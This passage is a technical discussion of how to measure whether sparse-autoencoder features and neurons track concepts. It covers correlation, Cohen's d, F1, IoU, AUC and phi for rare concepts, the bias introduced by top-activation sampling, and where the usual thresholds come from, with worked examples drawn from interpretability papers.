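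The square of r is the share of variance explained, which is easy to misread. A feature that is positive on every French token and zero on all others detects French without error. But if 1% of tokens are French and the feature's activation on them has a standard deviation equal to its mean, r is only 0.71 and r² only 0.50. The unexplained half of the variance comes entirely from differences in activation among French tokens. Small values can also look more negligible than they are. If half the tokens are French and a feature fires on 55% of them and on 45% of the rest, r² is just 1%.

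Spearman's rank correlation replaces each value with its rank, gives tied values their average rank, and then applies Pearson's formula. This makes it less sensitive to extreme activations. In the six-token example, changing the last French token's activation from 4 to 40 would leave Spearman's coefficient at 0.52 but lower Pearson's r from 0.63 to 0.48, even though the feature would be more active on French.

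This robustness has a drawback for SAE features, because they are zero on most tokens and all the zeros tie. Suppose that 10,000 of a million tokens are French, and a feature fires at strength 10 on half of the French tokens and at strength 0.5 on 20,000 other tokens. Pearson's r is 0.70, but Spearman's coefficient is only 0.31, because the weak firings rank almost as high as the strong ones. Which value is more informative depends on whether a weak activation should count as the feature responding.

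Cohen's d is the difference between the two means divided by the pooled standard deviation, which describes the spread of activations within the groups:

d = (m₁ − m₀) / s_pooled.

Prevalence doesn't appear in this formula, but it does appear in the formula for r. The conversion follows from the fact that the total variance is the variance within the groups plus the variance between them. If one measures activation in units of s_pooled, the variance within the groups is 1, the means differ by d and the total variance is 1 + p(1 − p)d². Putting these values into the point-biserial formula gives

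r = d / √(d² + 1/(p(1 − p))).

For large samples, r = d/√(d² + 1/(p(1 − p))), where p is the prevalence. With d = 1 and a prevalence of 50%, 1/(p(1 − p)) is 4, so r is 1/√5, or 0.45. With d still at 1 and a prevalence of 1%, 1/(p(1 − p)) is about 101, so r is about 1/√102, or 0.10.

| Prevalence | r when d = 1 | r when d = 2 | r when d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
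| 1% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

The same separation between the groups can therefore look strong or weak. A test set with equal numbers of French and non-French tokens will give a much higher r than ordinary web text with little French, even if the feature behaves identically on both.

The lower r reflects a real difficulty, though. If activations in both groups follow normal distributions with d = 1, and the feature counts as firing whenever its activation exceeds the French mean, it would fire on half of the French tokens and 16% of the others. French tokens would then account for 76% of its firings in the balanced test set, but only 3% if 1% of tokens were French.

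A high d can also be misleading. Melander and colleagues use a correlation cutoff of 0.2 for the components of an image classifier. If each of their 1,000 classes has 50 of the 50,000 images, prevalence is 0.1%, and a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to a d of about 6.5, which would be enormous in most fields. But suppose a component either fires or doesn't, and fires on 10 of the 50 images in a class and on 40 other images. Its d is about 6.4, although it misses 80% of the class and 80% of its firings are on something else. The d is so high because the component rarely fires, which makes the standard deviation tiny. Neither r nor d is enough without the prevalence. One way to compare how such measures behave for rare concepts is to test them on neurons of known function.

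### Confidence intervals for a correlation

A confidence interval shows how far sampling error could have moved an estimate. For r, the usual method comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher. It is needed because r can't go beyond 1 or −1, so its sampling distribution is lopsided near the ends and its spread depends on the true correlation. Fisher's transformation,

z = ½ · ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

stretches the ends of the scale. The result is approximately normal, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) whatever the true correlation. To get a 95% interval, one adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors and converts both limits back to correlations.

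With r = 0.45 and n = 100, Fisher's z is 0.485 and its standard error is 0.102. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.286 to 0.684 on the transformed scale, or from 0.28 to 0.59 as correlations.

| n | 95% interval for r = 0.45 | 95% interval for r = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.28 to 0.59 | −0.19 to 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.434 to 0.466 | −0.015 to 0.025 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.448 to 0.452 | 0.003 to 0.007 |

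The last interval for the weak feature excludes zero, so reporting it conveys the result of the significance test. It also excludes all values above 0.007, which a p-value alone doesn't show.

The formula assumes independent observations and roughly normal data, but tokens from the same document are not independent and sparse features are not normally distributed. With the effective sample size of 91,000 calculated earlier, the interval for the weak feature would run from about −0.0015 to 0.0115. Resampling whole documents, as Schessl did with conversations, is safer than relying on the formula.

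Cohen suspected that psychologists seldom reported confidence intervals because the intervals were embarrassingly wide. In interpretability, they are often so narrow that they make a result look more certain than it is. At a million tokens, the interval around 0.45 extends less than 0.002 in either direction, but choices unrelated to sampling can move the estimate much further.

Errors in the labels are one example. Suppose that 1% of tokens are French and that perfect labels would give a correlation of 0.45. An automatic labeller misses a tenth of the French tokens and wrongly marks 1% of the others as French. It is right about 99% of the time, but if its errors are unrelated to the feature, the correlation falls to about 0.29. The 95% interval around 0.29 would be just as narrow, and 0.45 would lie far outside it.

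The choice of corpus has a similar effect. A feature with d = 1 has a correlation of 0.10 when 1% of the text is French and 0.14 when 2% is. That change is about 20 times the margin of error at a million tokens. The choice of measure also matters, since the feature with strong and weak firings scored 0.70 by one coefficient and 0.31 by another on the same data. Collecting more tokens of the same kind would narrow the intervals but would not reduce these differences. Repeating the analysis with another corpus, labeller or measure would give a better idea of the uncertainty.

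### A result 954 standard deviations from chance

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) examined whether SAE features that tend to fire in the same stretches of text also point in similar directions in activation space. This concerns groups of features rather than one feature and a concept, but it shows that statistical significance can be a poor guide to the strength of a relationship.

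Researchers ran 50,000 documents through the language model Gemma-2-2b and recorded which of about 16,000 features fired together within blocks of 256 tokens. For each pair of features they computed phi, which is Pearson's r for two yes-or-no variables, and used it to group the features into clusters. They also clustered the features using only their directions. They compared the two groupings using adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. The observed value was 954 standard deviations from the average after shuffling the labels of one grouping. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's cluster from its direction, and its accuracy was 74 standard deviations from the average for random directions.

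Li and colleagues conclude that the correspondence is not a statistical fluke. Their numbers support this, but don't show that the correspondence is close. They measure it in standard deviations of the shuffled values, and with 16,000 features one standard deviation is very small. If there were two clusters of equal size, it would be about 0.00006, so 954 standard deviations would be an adjusted mutual information of about 0.06. The two groupings would then agree on about 64% of the features, compared with 50% by chance. With ten equal clusters, 954 standard deviations would be an adjusted mutual information of about 0.16.

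A distance of 954 standard deviations from chance is also not evidence of a stronger result than 74. Mutual information grows roughly with the square of a weak association, so its distance from chance in standard deviations grows with n rather than √n. In the two-cluster example, the agreement between the groupings is 954 standard deviations from chance when measured by mutual information. Phi for the same groupings would be about 0.29, which is only 37 standard deviations from zero.

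Li and colleagues plot the values of both measures, which are more useful for judging strength. They also plot how often each cluster is the most active in different types of document. One cluster is disproportionately active on code and mathematics, and readers can assess this finding without knowing the null distribution.

### Ranking the features of robot-control models

Effect sizes can also guide the search for features. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They trained SAEs that keep only the 64 most active features at each token and set the rest to zero. To find features for a concept, such as a type of motion or an object, they compared recorded episodes of tasks with and without the concept. For each episode they took a feature's highest activation over the tokens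 that encode the robot's actions, and from these values they calculated Cohen's d. They ranked features by

score = d × frequency,

where frequency is the share of samples in which the feature is among the 64 most active. A feature with a high average activation may still be absent from the active set in many individual samples, and Grant and colleagues consider such a feature less likely to affect what the model does.

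Their d uses Welch's variance, which doesn't assume that both groups have the same spread, so the conversion to r may not be exact. More importantly, they had only 100 to 200 episodes per concept, far fewer samples than in the million-token case. With 100 episodes in each group, a d of 1 has a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 1.3. At that sample size, if all 8,192 features in an SAE were unrelated to the concept, the largest d, positive or negative, would typically be about 0.55 in size, which Cohen would have called a medium effect. Shuffling the concept labels between tasks would show whether the top features exceed the chance level.

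Grant and colleagues tested the selected features by switching them off. Switching off a single feature had no effect on the robot's success in 28% to 92% of concept-task pairs, depending on the model. They take this as a sign that several features carry the same concept, but a feature that ranked at the top by chance could give the same result.

Multiplying by frequency also changes which features rank highest. A feature with a d of 3 that is active in 10% of samples scores 0.3, while one with a d of 0.5 that is active in 90% scores 0.45. This is useful when searching for features that are active often enough to influence behaviour, but it ranks features for rare concepts lower, because even a perfect detector is active only as often as its concept occurs.

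## Which measures work when a concept is rare

When a concept is rare, the same feature can look nearly perfect or nearly useless depending on which effect size researchers choose. Rare concepts come up often in practice. Each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, covers about 0.1% of the images, and SAE training favours features that seldom fire.

### Seven measures from one table

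Suppose a concept is present in 1,000 of a million inputs, a prevalence of 0.1%. A feature fires on all 1,000 and on 1% of the other 999,000, always with the same strength.

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 1,000 true positives (TP) | 9,990 false positives (FP) |
| Feature does not fire | 0 false negatives (FN) | 989,010 true negatives (TN) |

Precision is the share of firings on which the concept is present, TP/(TP + FP), which is 0.09 here. Recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature fires, TP/(TP + FN), which is 1. Two common scores combine them:

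F1 = 2·TP/(2·TP + FP + FN) = 0.17

IoU = TP/(TP + FP + FN) = 0.09

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. IoU (intersection over union) is the number of inputs where the concept is present and the feature fires, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. Since F1 = 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), the two scores rank features in the same order, but an F1 of 0.5 corresponds to an IoU of 0.33.

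AUC is the probability that a random input with the concept activates the feature more strongly than a random input without it, counting a tie as half. In the example, an input with the concept activates the feature more strongly than 99% of the inputs without it and ties with the remaining 1%, so AUC is 0.995.

The area under the precision–recall curve depends on how strongly the feature fires. It is the average of the precision values at each step as the activation threshold falls, with each value weighted by the gain in recall at that step. All firings in the example have the same strength, so only one step matters and the area is 0.09. If the feature fired more strongly on the concept than on anything else, the area would be 1, because a high enough threshold would remove every false positive.

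Phi, the yes-or-no form of Pearson's correlation, often appears in machine-learning papers as the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

phi = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)) = 0.30

The same feature therefore has an AUC of 0.995 but a precision of only 0.09. Its AUC is high, and its Cohen's d of about 10 is very large, because it separates inputs with the concept from inputs without it very well. But inputs without the concept outnumber the others by 999 to 1, so even if the feature fires on just 1% of them, the concept is absent in 91% of all firings.

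Plain accuracy is even less useful. It is 99.0% for this feature, but a feature that never fired would reach 99.9%. Balanced accuracy averages recall with the share of inputs without the concept on which the feature does not fire. Here it is 0.995, the same as AUC. *The MCC-F1 curve* (2020) recommends phi partly because balanced accuracy can be high even when precision is low.

### Phi as a mean of precision and recall

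For rare concepts, phi is close to the geometric mean of precision and recall, √(precision × recall). In the example this is √(0.091 × 1), or 0.302, while the exact phi is 0.300. Crall (2023), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, proves the general result, which ecologists had already noted without a proof. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula for phi by TN gives

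phi = (TP − FP·FN/TN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(1 + FP/TN)(1 + FN/TN)).

As the number of true negatives (TN) grows, every fraction with TN in the denominator approaches zero. This leaves TP/√((TP + FP)(TP + FN)), the geometric mean of precision and recall.

The geometric mean of precision and recall approximates phi only when both the concept and the feature's firings are rare. If the feature fired on half of the inputs that lack the concept, the geometric mean would be 0.045 and phi only 0.032. The two also differ for a feature that fires at random, because phi is zero on average but precision and recall are both slightly above zero.

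When a concept is rare, phi is close to the geometric mean of precision and recall. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is never higher than the geometric mean, so phi is usually higher than F1, and the gap widens as precision and recall move apart. For example, phi is 0.30 both for a feature with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.09 and for a feature with 0.3 on both, but F1 is 0.17 for the first and 0.30 for the second. Researchers who think a feature should do reasonably well on both precision and recall have some reason to prefer F1.

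All these scores except AUC and recall depend on how common the concept is. In the next table, the feature always has a recall of 1 and a false-firing rate of 1%, and only the prevalence changes.

| Prevalence | AUC | Precision | F1 | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.995 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 0.1% | 0.995 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
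| 0.01% | 0.995 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

AUC is a good choice for comparing one feature across corpora. The feature is the same in every row of the table, but precision drops from 0.99 to 0.10 because the corpus changes, so precision describes the corpus as much as the feature. However, a claim that a feature tracks French is usually a claim about what its firing indicates in some body of text, and AUC is a poor guide to that when French is rare. Precision is p·R/(p·R + (1 − p)·F), where R is recall, F is the false-firing rate and p is prevalence, so a paper that reports all three lets readers work out the precision for their own corpus.

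### Removing and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by spoiling the labels and checking whether the score went down. The activations stayed the same throughout.

Their motivating example is a neuron that fires on pets. In a dataset of six pictures, it fires on two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo.

| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
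| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only IoU singles out "pet" as the correct label, because recall gives the same score to labels that are too narrow and precision gives the same score to one that is too broad.

This table uses the usual names, but Oikarinen and colleagues use them the other way round. They treat the feature's activation as the truth and the label as a prediction of it, so their "recall" is the share of firings on which the concept is present, which most people call precision. In their appendix, they define "inverse AUC" as the usual AUC, which ranks inputs by activation and checks the ranking against the labels. Their "AUC" ranks inputs by label and checks the ranking against the firings. They also reverse the area under the precision–recall curve in this way.

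The missing-labels test generalises the "dog" case. It deletes each positive label with probability one half, making the concept too narrow. The extra-labels test generalises the "animal" case by adding positive labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many. If the original label was correct, both changes make it worse, so a sound measure should give a lower score. After rescaling every measure to run from 0 to 1, Oikarinen and colleagues calculated the share of neurons whose score fell by more than 0.001. A measure passed if this share exceeded 90% in both tests, for real neurons and for simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly.

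For the feature in the rare-concept example, the two changes would have these effects:

| Measure | Original labels | Half removed | Doubled at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.505 |
| Precision | 0.091 | 0.045 | 0.092 |
| AUC | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.748 |
| F1 | 0.167 | 0.087 | 0.156 |
| Phi | 0.300 | 0.212 | 0.212 |

AUC hardly changes when half of the labels are missing. The 500 inputs that lost their labels now count as false positives, but there are 999,000 other inputs without the label, so the false-firing rate rises only from 1% to 1.05%. F1 and phi both fall noticeably because they depend on the share of firings that are false positives, and there are far fewer firings than inputs without the label.

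Oikarinen and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulated neurons. For a perfect detector of a concept with prevalence p, removing half of the labels lowers AUC by p/(2(2 − p)), which approaches zero as p does. The same change lowers F1 by a third at any prevalence.

| Prevalence | Fall in AUC | Fall in accuracy | Fall in correlation (rescaled) | Fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.9% | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
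| 10% | 0.026 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 1% | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 0.1% | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

Oikarinen and colleagues attribute most failures to class imbalance, meaning that one label is much rarer than the other. At a prevalence of 10% or more, nearly all the measures detect the damage. At 0.1%, AUC and accuracy fall by less than the margin. When the researchers lowered the margin to 0.0001 for one image classifier, the share of neurons on which AUC fell by more than the margin rose from 21% to 78%, but AUC would still fail at that margin if the concept were rare enough.

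### Which measures passed

Oikarinen and colleagues ran experiments on real neurons in eight settings, including image classifiers, a model that recognises the attributes of birds, and two versions of the language model GPT-2. Besides the two label tests, they checked how well each measure identified the function of neurons whose function was known, such as the output neuron for one image class. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a concept and used the area under the precision–recall curve to measure how well the scores ranked correct pairs above incorrect ones. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give about 0.

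The paper's main text gives ten settings for this last comparison, while the caption of its results table gives eight. Ten is right, since the appendix lists ten settings and the average of their results matches the table.

| Measure | Name in the paper | Missing labels | Extra labels | Known functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | Cosine | 99% | 99% | 0.87 |
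| Precision–recall area, firing as truth | AUPRC | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| F1 | F1-score | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| IoU | IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Recall | Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| AUC, firing as truth | AUC | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| AUC, label as truth (usual) | Inverse AUC | 53% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Precision–recall area, label as truth (usual) | Inverse AUPRC | 99% | 96% | 0.69 |
| Precision | Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
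| Spearman correlation | Spearman correlation | 64% | 49% | 0.09 |

Only the first five passed everything. The percentages near 50 come mostly from chance. Removing random labels leaves recall about the same on average, so it falls slightly for some neurons and rises slightly for others.

The usual precision–recall area narrowly failed. It passed for rare concepts and failed only for simulated neurons whose concept is present in 49.9% of inputs, where doubling the labels marks almost everything as positive. Its low score on known functions is probably due to very common concepts. A random feature's expected precision equals the concept's prevalence, so this area is high for any feature paired with a very common concept. For an ImageNet classifier, the measure scored 0.9999 with only the 1,000 original classes, but 0.11 after the researchers added 400 broader categories, each covering several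 classes. Correlation still scored 0.94 with the added categories.

Cosine similarity does well because, with binary activations and labels, it equals √(precision × recall), which is nearly the same as phi when the concept is rare. Unlike correlation, though, it changes when a constant is added to every activation. Adding 1 to the activations of the bird-attribute neurons reduced the cosine score on known functions from 0.90 to 0.04. SAE features are less vulnerable to this because they are exactly zero when inactive, but Oikarinen and colleagues still prefer correlation.

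Spearman's coefficient depends on the ranks of all inputs, and when a concept is rare, nearly all inputs have neither the concept nor any notable activation. The coefficient scored 0.002 on the ImageNet classes but 0.42 on the bird attributes, which are present in at least 5% of the pictures. This difference is consistent with class imbalance lowering the score.

Correlation beat F1 in all ten settings, though several settings share the same network, so they are not ten independent confirmations. Part of the advantage comes from using the full range of activations, whereas F1 needs an activation threshold, and one threshold rarely suits every neuron in a layer. In the three settings where a model supplied graded labels, the area under the precision–recall curve, with firing treated as the truth, did better than correlation. This measure ranks inputs by their labels, so yes-or-no labels give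 it only two values to rank by, while graded labels let it use the labelling model's confidence. That could matter to SAE researchers, who often get their labels from a language model.

F1 also passed less reliably than its average suggests. On the output neurons of a classifier for photographs of places, it fell in only 57% of cases when labels were missing. A very high activation threshold could explain this. If a feature fires on 5 of a concept's 1,000 occurrences and nowhere else, its F1 is about 0.01. Removing half the labels leaves about 2.5 hits on 500 labeled occurrences, so F1 stays at about 0.01.

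The 18 measures included the raw difference in mean activation but not Cohen's d. The raw difference failed the missing-labels test at 60%. Cohen's d divides that difference by the standard deviation, which helps only a little. In the rare-concept example, removing half of the labels would lower d from 10.0 to 9.7.

Two measures that each fail alone can work when combined. Precision misses labels that are too broad and recall misses labels that are too narrow, but their harmonic mean, F1, detects both. Oikarinen and colleagues found that the harmonic mean of the two versions of AUC also passed the simulated tests.

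### Scoring the strongest activations

Many studies of rare features have not used a random sample of inputs. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activations from the explanation, and the score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain that a neuron activates so rarely that a small sample of random text may not represent its activity. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of the neuron's top-activating text and random text, a method known as top-and-random sampling.

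Measuring correlation on a mixture of random inputs and inputs on which the feature fires can inflate it considerably. Suppose a concept is present in 10,000 of a million inputs, and the feature fires on 1,000 of these and on nothing else. The feature misses 90% of the concept's occurrences, and its correlation with the concept over all inputs is 0.31. Now suppose the sample consists of 25 inputs on which the feature fires and 25 chosen at random. All of the first 25 have the concept. Each random input has a 0.9% chance of being one of the missed occurrences, so about 80% of such samples contain none, and the correlation in those samples is exactly 1.

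Sampling can miss weak firings in the same way. In the original rare-concept example, suppose the feature fires with strength 2 on the concept and strength 1 on the 9,990 other inputs where it fires. The correlation over all inputs is 0.53. The 25 strongest activations all come from the concept, and about 78% of random samples of 25 include no weak firing. In those cases, the combined sample again gives a correlation of 1. The concept is also far more common in the combined sample than in the full data, which raises the correlation for a given Cohen's d.

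EleutherAI, a research organisation, describes a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". An explanation that mentions only "stop" is too broad, and a model using it would predict that the feature fires on every "stop". Its predictions could still correlate highly with the actual activations, because the sample contains few uses of "stop" after other words.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, show that a wrong explanation can get a perfect score. Bills and colleagues scored explanations on ten text excerpts, five with top activations and five random. If a neuron fires only on "2000" and the explanation says "2000 and 2001", the error can show up only in excerpts that contain "2001". If 0.1% of excerpts do, the chance that any of the five random ones does is about 0.5%, so the test would miss the error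 about 99.5% of the time.

Huang and colleagues then tested 300 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing words that fitted each explanation, and a search of a large corpus supplied text that activated the neuron. Only 64% of the strings that fitted the explanation activated the neuron, and only 50% of the activating strings fitted the explanation. They also swap the names here, calling the first figure precision and the second recall. The mean F1 was 0.56, which is a serious problem for explanations that had scored so high. Within this group, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score, but this is weak evidence against that score because all 300 neurons came from the narrow range between 0.8 and 1.

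Oikarinen and colleagues reproduced the effect with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random inputs. When they added labels, correlation computed on this mixture fell in only 60% of cases, while ordinary correlation fell in nearly 100%. On known functions, correlation scored 0.66 with the mixture and 0.88 with ordinary sampling.

### Sampling and labelling rare concepts

Oversampling strong activations is acceptable if the calculation corrects for it. If a sample of 50 from a million inputs takes 25 from the top 0.2% and 25 from the rest, each of the first 25 represents 80 inputs and each of the second 25 represents about 40,000. Weighting the inputs by these numbers removes the systematic exaggeration, but a single unexpected label among the second 25 then changes the result drastically.

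Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, choose inputs more efficiently. A cheap image-and-text model first guesses where the concept is present. The chance of selecting an input is then roughly proportional to the size of

(activation − mean) × (guessed label − mean),

with both terms in standard deviations. These are the inputs that contribute most to the correlation. Human raters label the selection, and the calculation divides each input's contribution by its chance of selection. On an image classifier, this reached the same accuracy as uniform sampling with about one-thirtieth as many labels.

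Labelling errors are harder to avoid. The raters, recruited through the online task marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, were wrong about 13% of the time. For a concept with a prevalence of 0.1%, a million of these labels would include 870 true positives and about 130,000 false ones, and a perfect feature would have a correlation of only 0.07 with the labels. A majority vote among nine raters with independent errors would reduce the error rate to 0.3%, but false positives would still outnumber true ones three to one, and the correlation would be 0.50.

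*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation* combines the ratings using Bayes' rule, starting from the assumption that any concept is unlikely to be present. With a starting probability of 1%, one positive rating raises the probability to only 6%, and three positive ratings out of three raise it to 75%. The researchers estimated that this cut the number of ratings needed by another factor of five, for a total reduction by a factor of about 150. A later version, *Beyond Top Activations*, gives a lower total, a factor of about 40.

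Many human evaluations measure only precision, partly because labeling takes work and precision requires labels only for the inputs on which the feature fires. Measuring recall also requires finding occurrences of the concept that the feature missed, and for a rare concept those are scattered among a huge number of irrelevant inputs.

### Good rankings without a cutoff

Oikarinen and colleagues present their tests as necessary but not sufficient conditions for a good measure. A measure's score has to fall when the labels get worse, but the tests don't check whether it falls by a sensible amount. The known-function comparison is stricter, but most of its neurons are output neurons trained to match exactly the concepts in question. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden neurons and SAE features may behave differently.

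The tests also add or remove labels at random, whereas real mistakes follow the meaning of the concept. To check whether this matters, the researchers replaced the random labels with real categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings, using a broader category for the extra-labels test and a narrower one for the missing-labels test. Correlation still fell in nearly every case. In the missing-labels test, F1 fell in 92% of cases, compared with 97% when the labels were random. This suggests that the results hold for concepts that are too broad or too narrow, but the check did not cover concepts that only overlap with the right one, such as "text with accented letters" for a feature that responds to French.

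Even if a measure always ranks the right concept first, the feature may not track that concept well. The best label on a list may be a poor one, particularly if the right concept is missing. In the known-function comparison, the right concept was always on the list, so the measures only had to rank it above the wrong ones. A phi of 0.30 can mean that the feature catches every occurrence but is wrong 91% of the time it fires, or that it is always right when it fires but misses 91% of occurrences. A phi cutoff of 0.5 would accept the feature with a 1% false-firing rate for a concept found in 1% of inputs, where its phi is 0.71, but reject it for one found in 0.1%.

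## Where to set thresholds and what a threshold sweep shows

A claim that a feature tracks a concept usually depends on two thresholds. The activation threshold determines when the feature counts as firing, and the association threshold determines how closely its firings must match the concept. Both are often round numbers between 0 and 1, which makes them easy to confuse.

The choice of activation threshold can decide whether a feature passes the association threshold. For example, a feature that fires with strength 2 on all 1,000 occurrences of a concept and with strength 1 on 9,990 other inputs has an F1 of 0.17 if the activation threshold is 0. Raising the activation threshold to 1.5 removes the false positives and increases the F1 to 1. Researchers who set the association threshold at an F1 of 0.5 would therefore reject the feature at the lower activation threshold and accept it at the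 higher one. Pearson's correlation needs no activation threshold, but counting the features that track a concept still requires an association threshold.

### Where the common cutoffs came from

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced an influential early cutoff for image classifiers. It compared the networks' units with pixel-by-pixel labels for objects, materials, colours and other concepts. The researchers set each unit's activation threshold so that it fired at 0.5% of image locations, and counted the unit as a detector of a concept if the IoU was above 0.04. They defended 0.04 on the grounds that other cutoffs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The stable ranking supports comparisons between networks, but doesn't show that a unit with an IoU of 0.05 detects anything in the ordinary sense of the word.

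For a unit that fires at 0.5% of locations, an IoU cutoff of 0.04 is a low bar on small concepts but can be impossible to reach on large ones. If a concept covers 1% of locations, the unit can pass with about 12% of its firings on the concept and about 6% of the concept covered. If the concept covers 5% of locations, the unit can cover at most a tenth of it, so its IoU can't exceed 0.1. If the concept covers more than 12.5%, the unit's IoU will stay below 0.04 even if it fires only on the concept.

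Studies of protein models have a different convention. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on ESM-2, a protein language model. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a protein database that experts annotate by hand, and counted the features with an F1 above 0.5 for at least one concept. The best layer had 2,548 such features, while no layer had more than 46 neurons that met the same threshold. Simon and Zou don't justify the 0.5 threshold when they describe their scoring.

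Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, followed Simon and Zou's procedure and so applied the same 0.5 cutoff to both the version of ESM-2 used in InterPLM and a much larger one. Using the same cutoff makes the two studies easier to compare, but it isn't independent evidence that 0.5 is the right value.

A feature can have an F1 above 0.5 for a concept without being specific to it. In InterPLM, three features passed this threshold for the TonB-dependent receptors, a family of barrel-shaped proteins, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the feature with 0.998 was specific to that family. The other two also fired on other barrel-shaped proteins, so "beta barrel" would be a better name for them. If the feature with 0.611 had perfect recall, its precision would be 0.44.

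The correlation cutoff of 0.2 that Melander and colleagues used for image classes also appears to be a working convention. They also plot the distribution of each component's highest correlation with any class, and the average of these values for each layer, so readers can compare methods without relying on the cutoff.

Cohen set the best-known cutoffs. He called a correlation of 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large, and gave 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as the corresponding values of d. He wanted to help psychologists plan their sample sizes, which requires guessing the effect size before collecting data. A medium effect was meant to be visible to the naked eye of a careful observer. His example of a d of 0.2 was the difference in height between 15- and 16-year-old girls. He recommended these values only where researchers had no better basis for a guess, so they have no special authority for neurons,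 although the study of reasoning features mentioned earlier uses them to describe its effect sizes.

The two sets of values also conflict when a concept is rare. At a prevalence of 50%, a large d of 0.8 corresponds to a correlation of 0.37, which is only medium. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it corresponds to a correlation of 0.025, well below what Cohen called small.

The next table puts the cutoffs on a common scale. It assumes a rare concept and a binary feature, so phi is close to the geometric mean of precision and recall.

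| Association threshold | Precision needed if recall is 1 | Value needed if precision and recall are equal |
|---|---|---|
| IoU > 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| r > 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| r > 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| r > 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| r > 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| F1 > 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

A feature can pass even the strictest cutoff in the table when two-thirds of its firings are on something other than French. That may be good enough for a list of candidates, but few people would call it a French feature without qualification.

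### Choosing the activation threshold

A threshold sweep repeats an analysis over a range of thresholds. For the activation threshold, the procedure is:

1. Split the labelled data into a selection part and a reporting part, keeping each document or protein whole.
2. Divide each feature's activations by its maximum, so that they run from 0 to 1.
3. For each value t in a grid, count the feature as firing wherever its scaled activation exceeds t.
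4. Compute the F1 of every feature–concept pair at every t on the selection part, and keep the t with the highest F1 for each pair.
5. Keep the best feature for each concept, or every pair above the association threshold.
6. Score the pairs that remain on the reporting part, without changing the feature or t.

Simon and Zou used thresholds of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. In *ProtSAE*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) used 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8. They needed the F1 scores to compare the features of ordinary SAEs with those of ProtSAE, a type of SAE that uses concept labels during training.

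The finer steps at the lower end of ProtSAE's grid can matter because activations are scaled by the feature's maximum, which is a single extreme value. Suppose a feature usually has an activation of 2 on its concept and 1.6 on unrelated inputs, but once reached 10. After scaling, the two usual values are 0.2 and 0.16. None of InterPLM's thresholds would separate them, since 0.15 is below both and 0.5 is above both. Scaling by a high percentile instead of the maximum would be more stable.

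The two studies also define recall differently. A protein domain is a section of a protein with its own structure or function and can be hundreds of amino acids long. One of InterPLM's features fires on only two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain. All of its firings in the test set are correct, but it covers so little of each domain that its ordinary recall is 0.011 and its F1 is about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore count a domain as found if the feature fires on at least one of its amino acids, while still calculating precision per amino acid. This change raises the feature's recall and F1 to 1.

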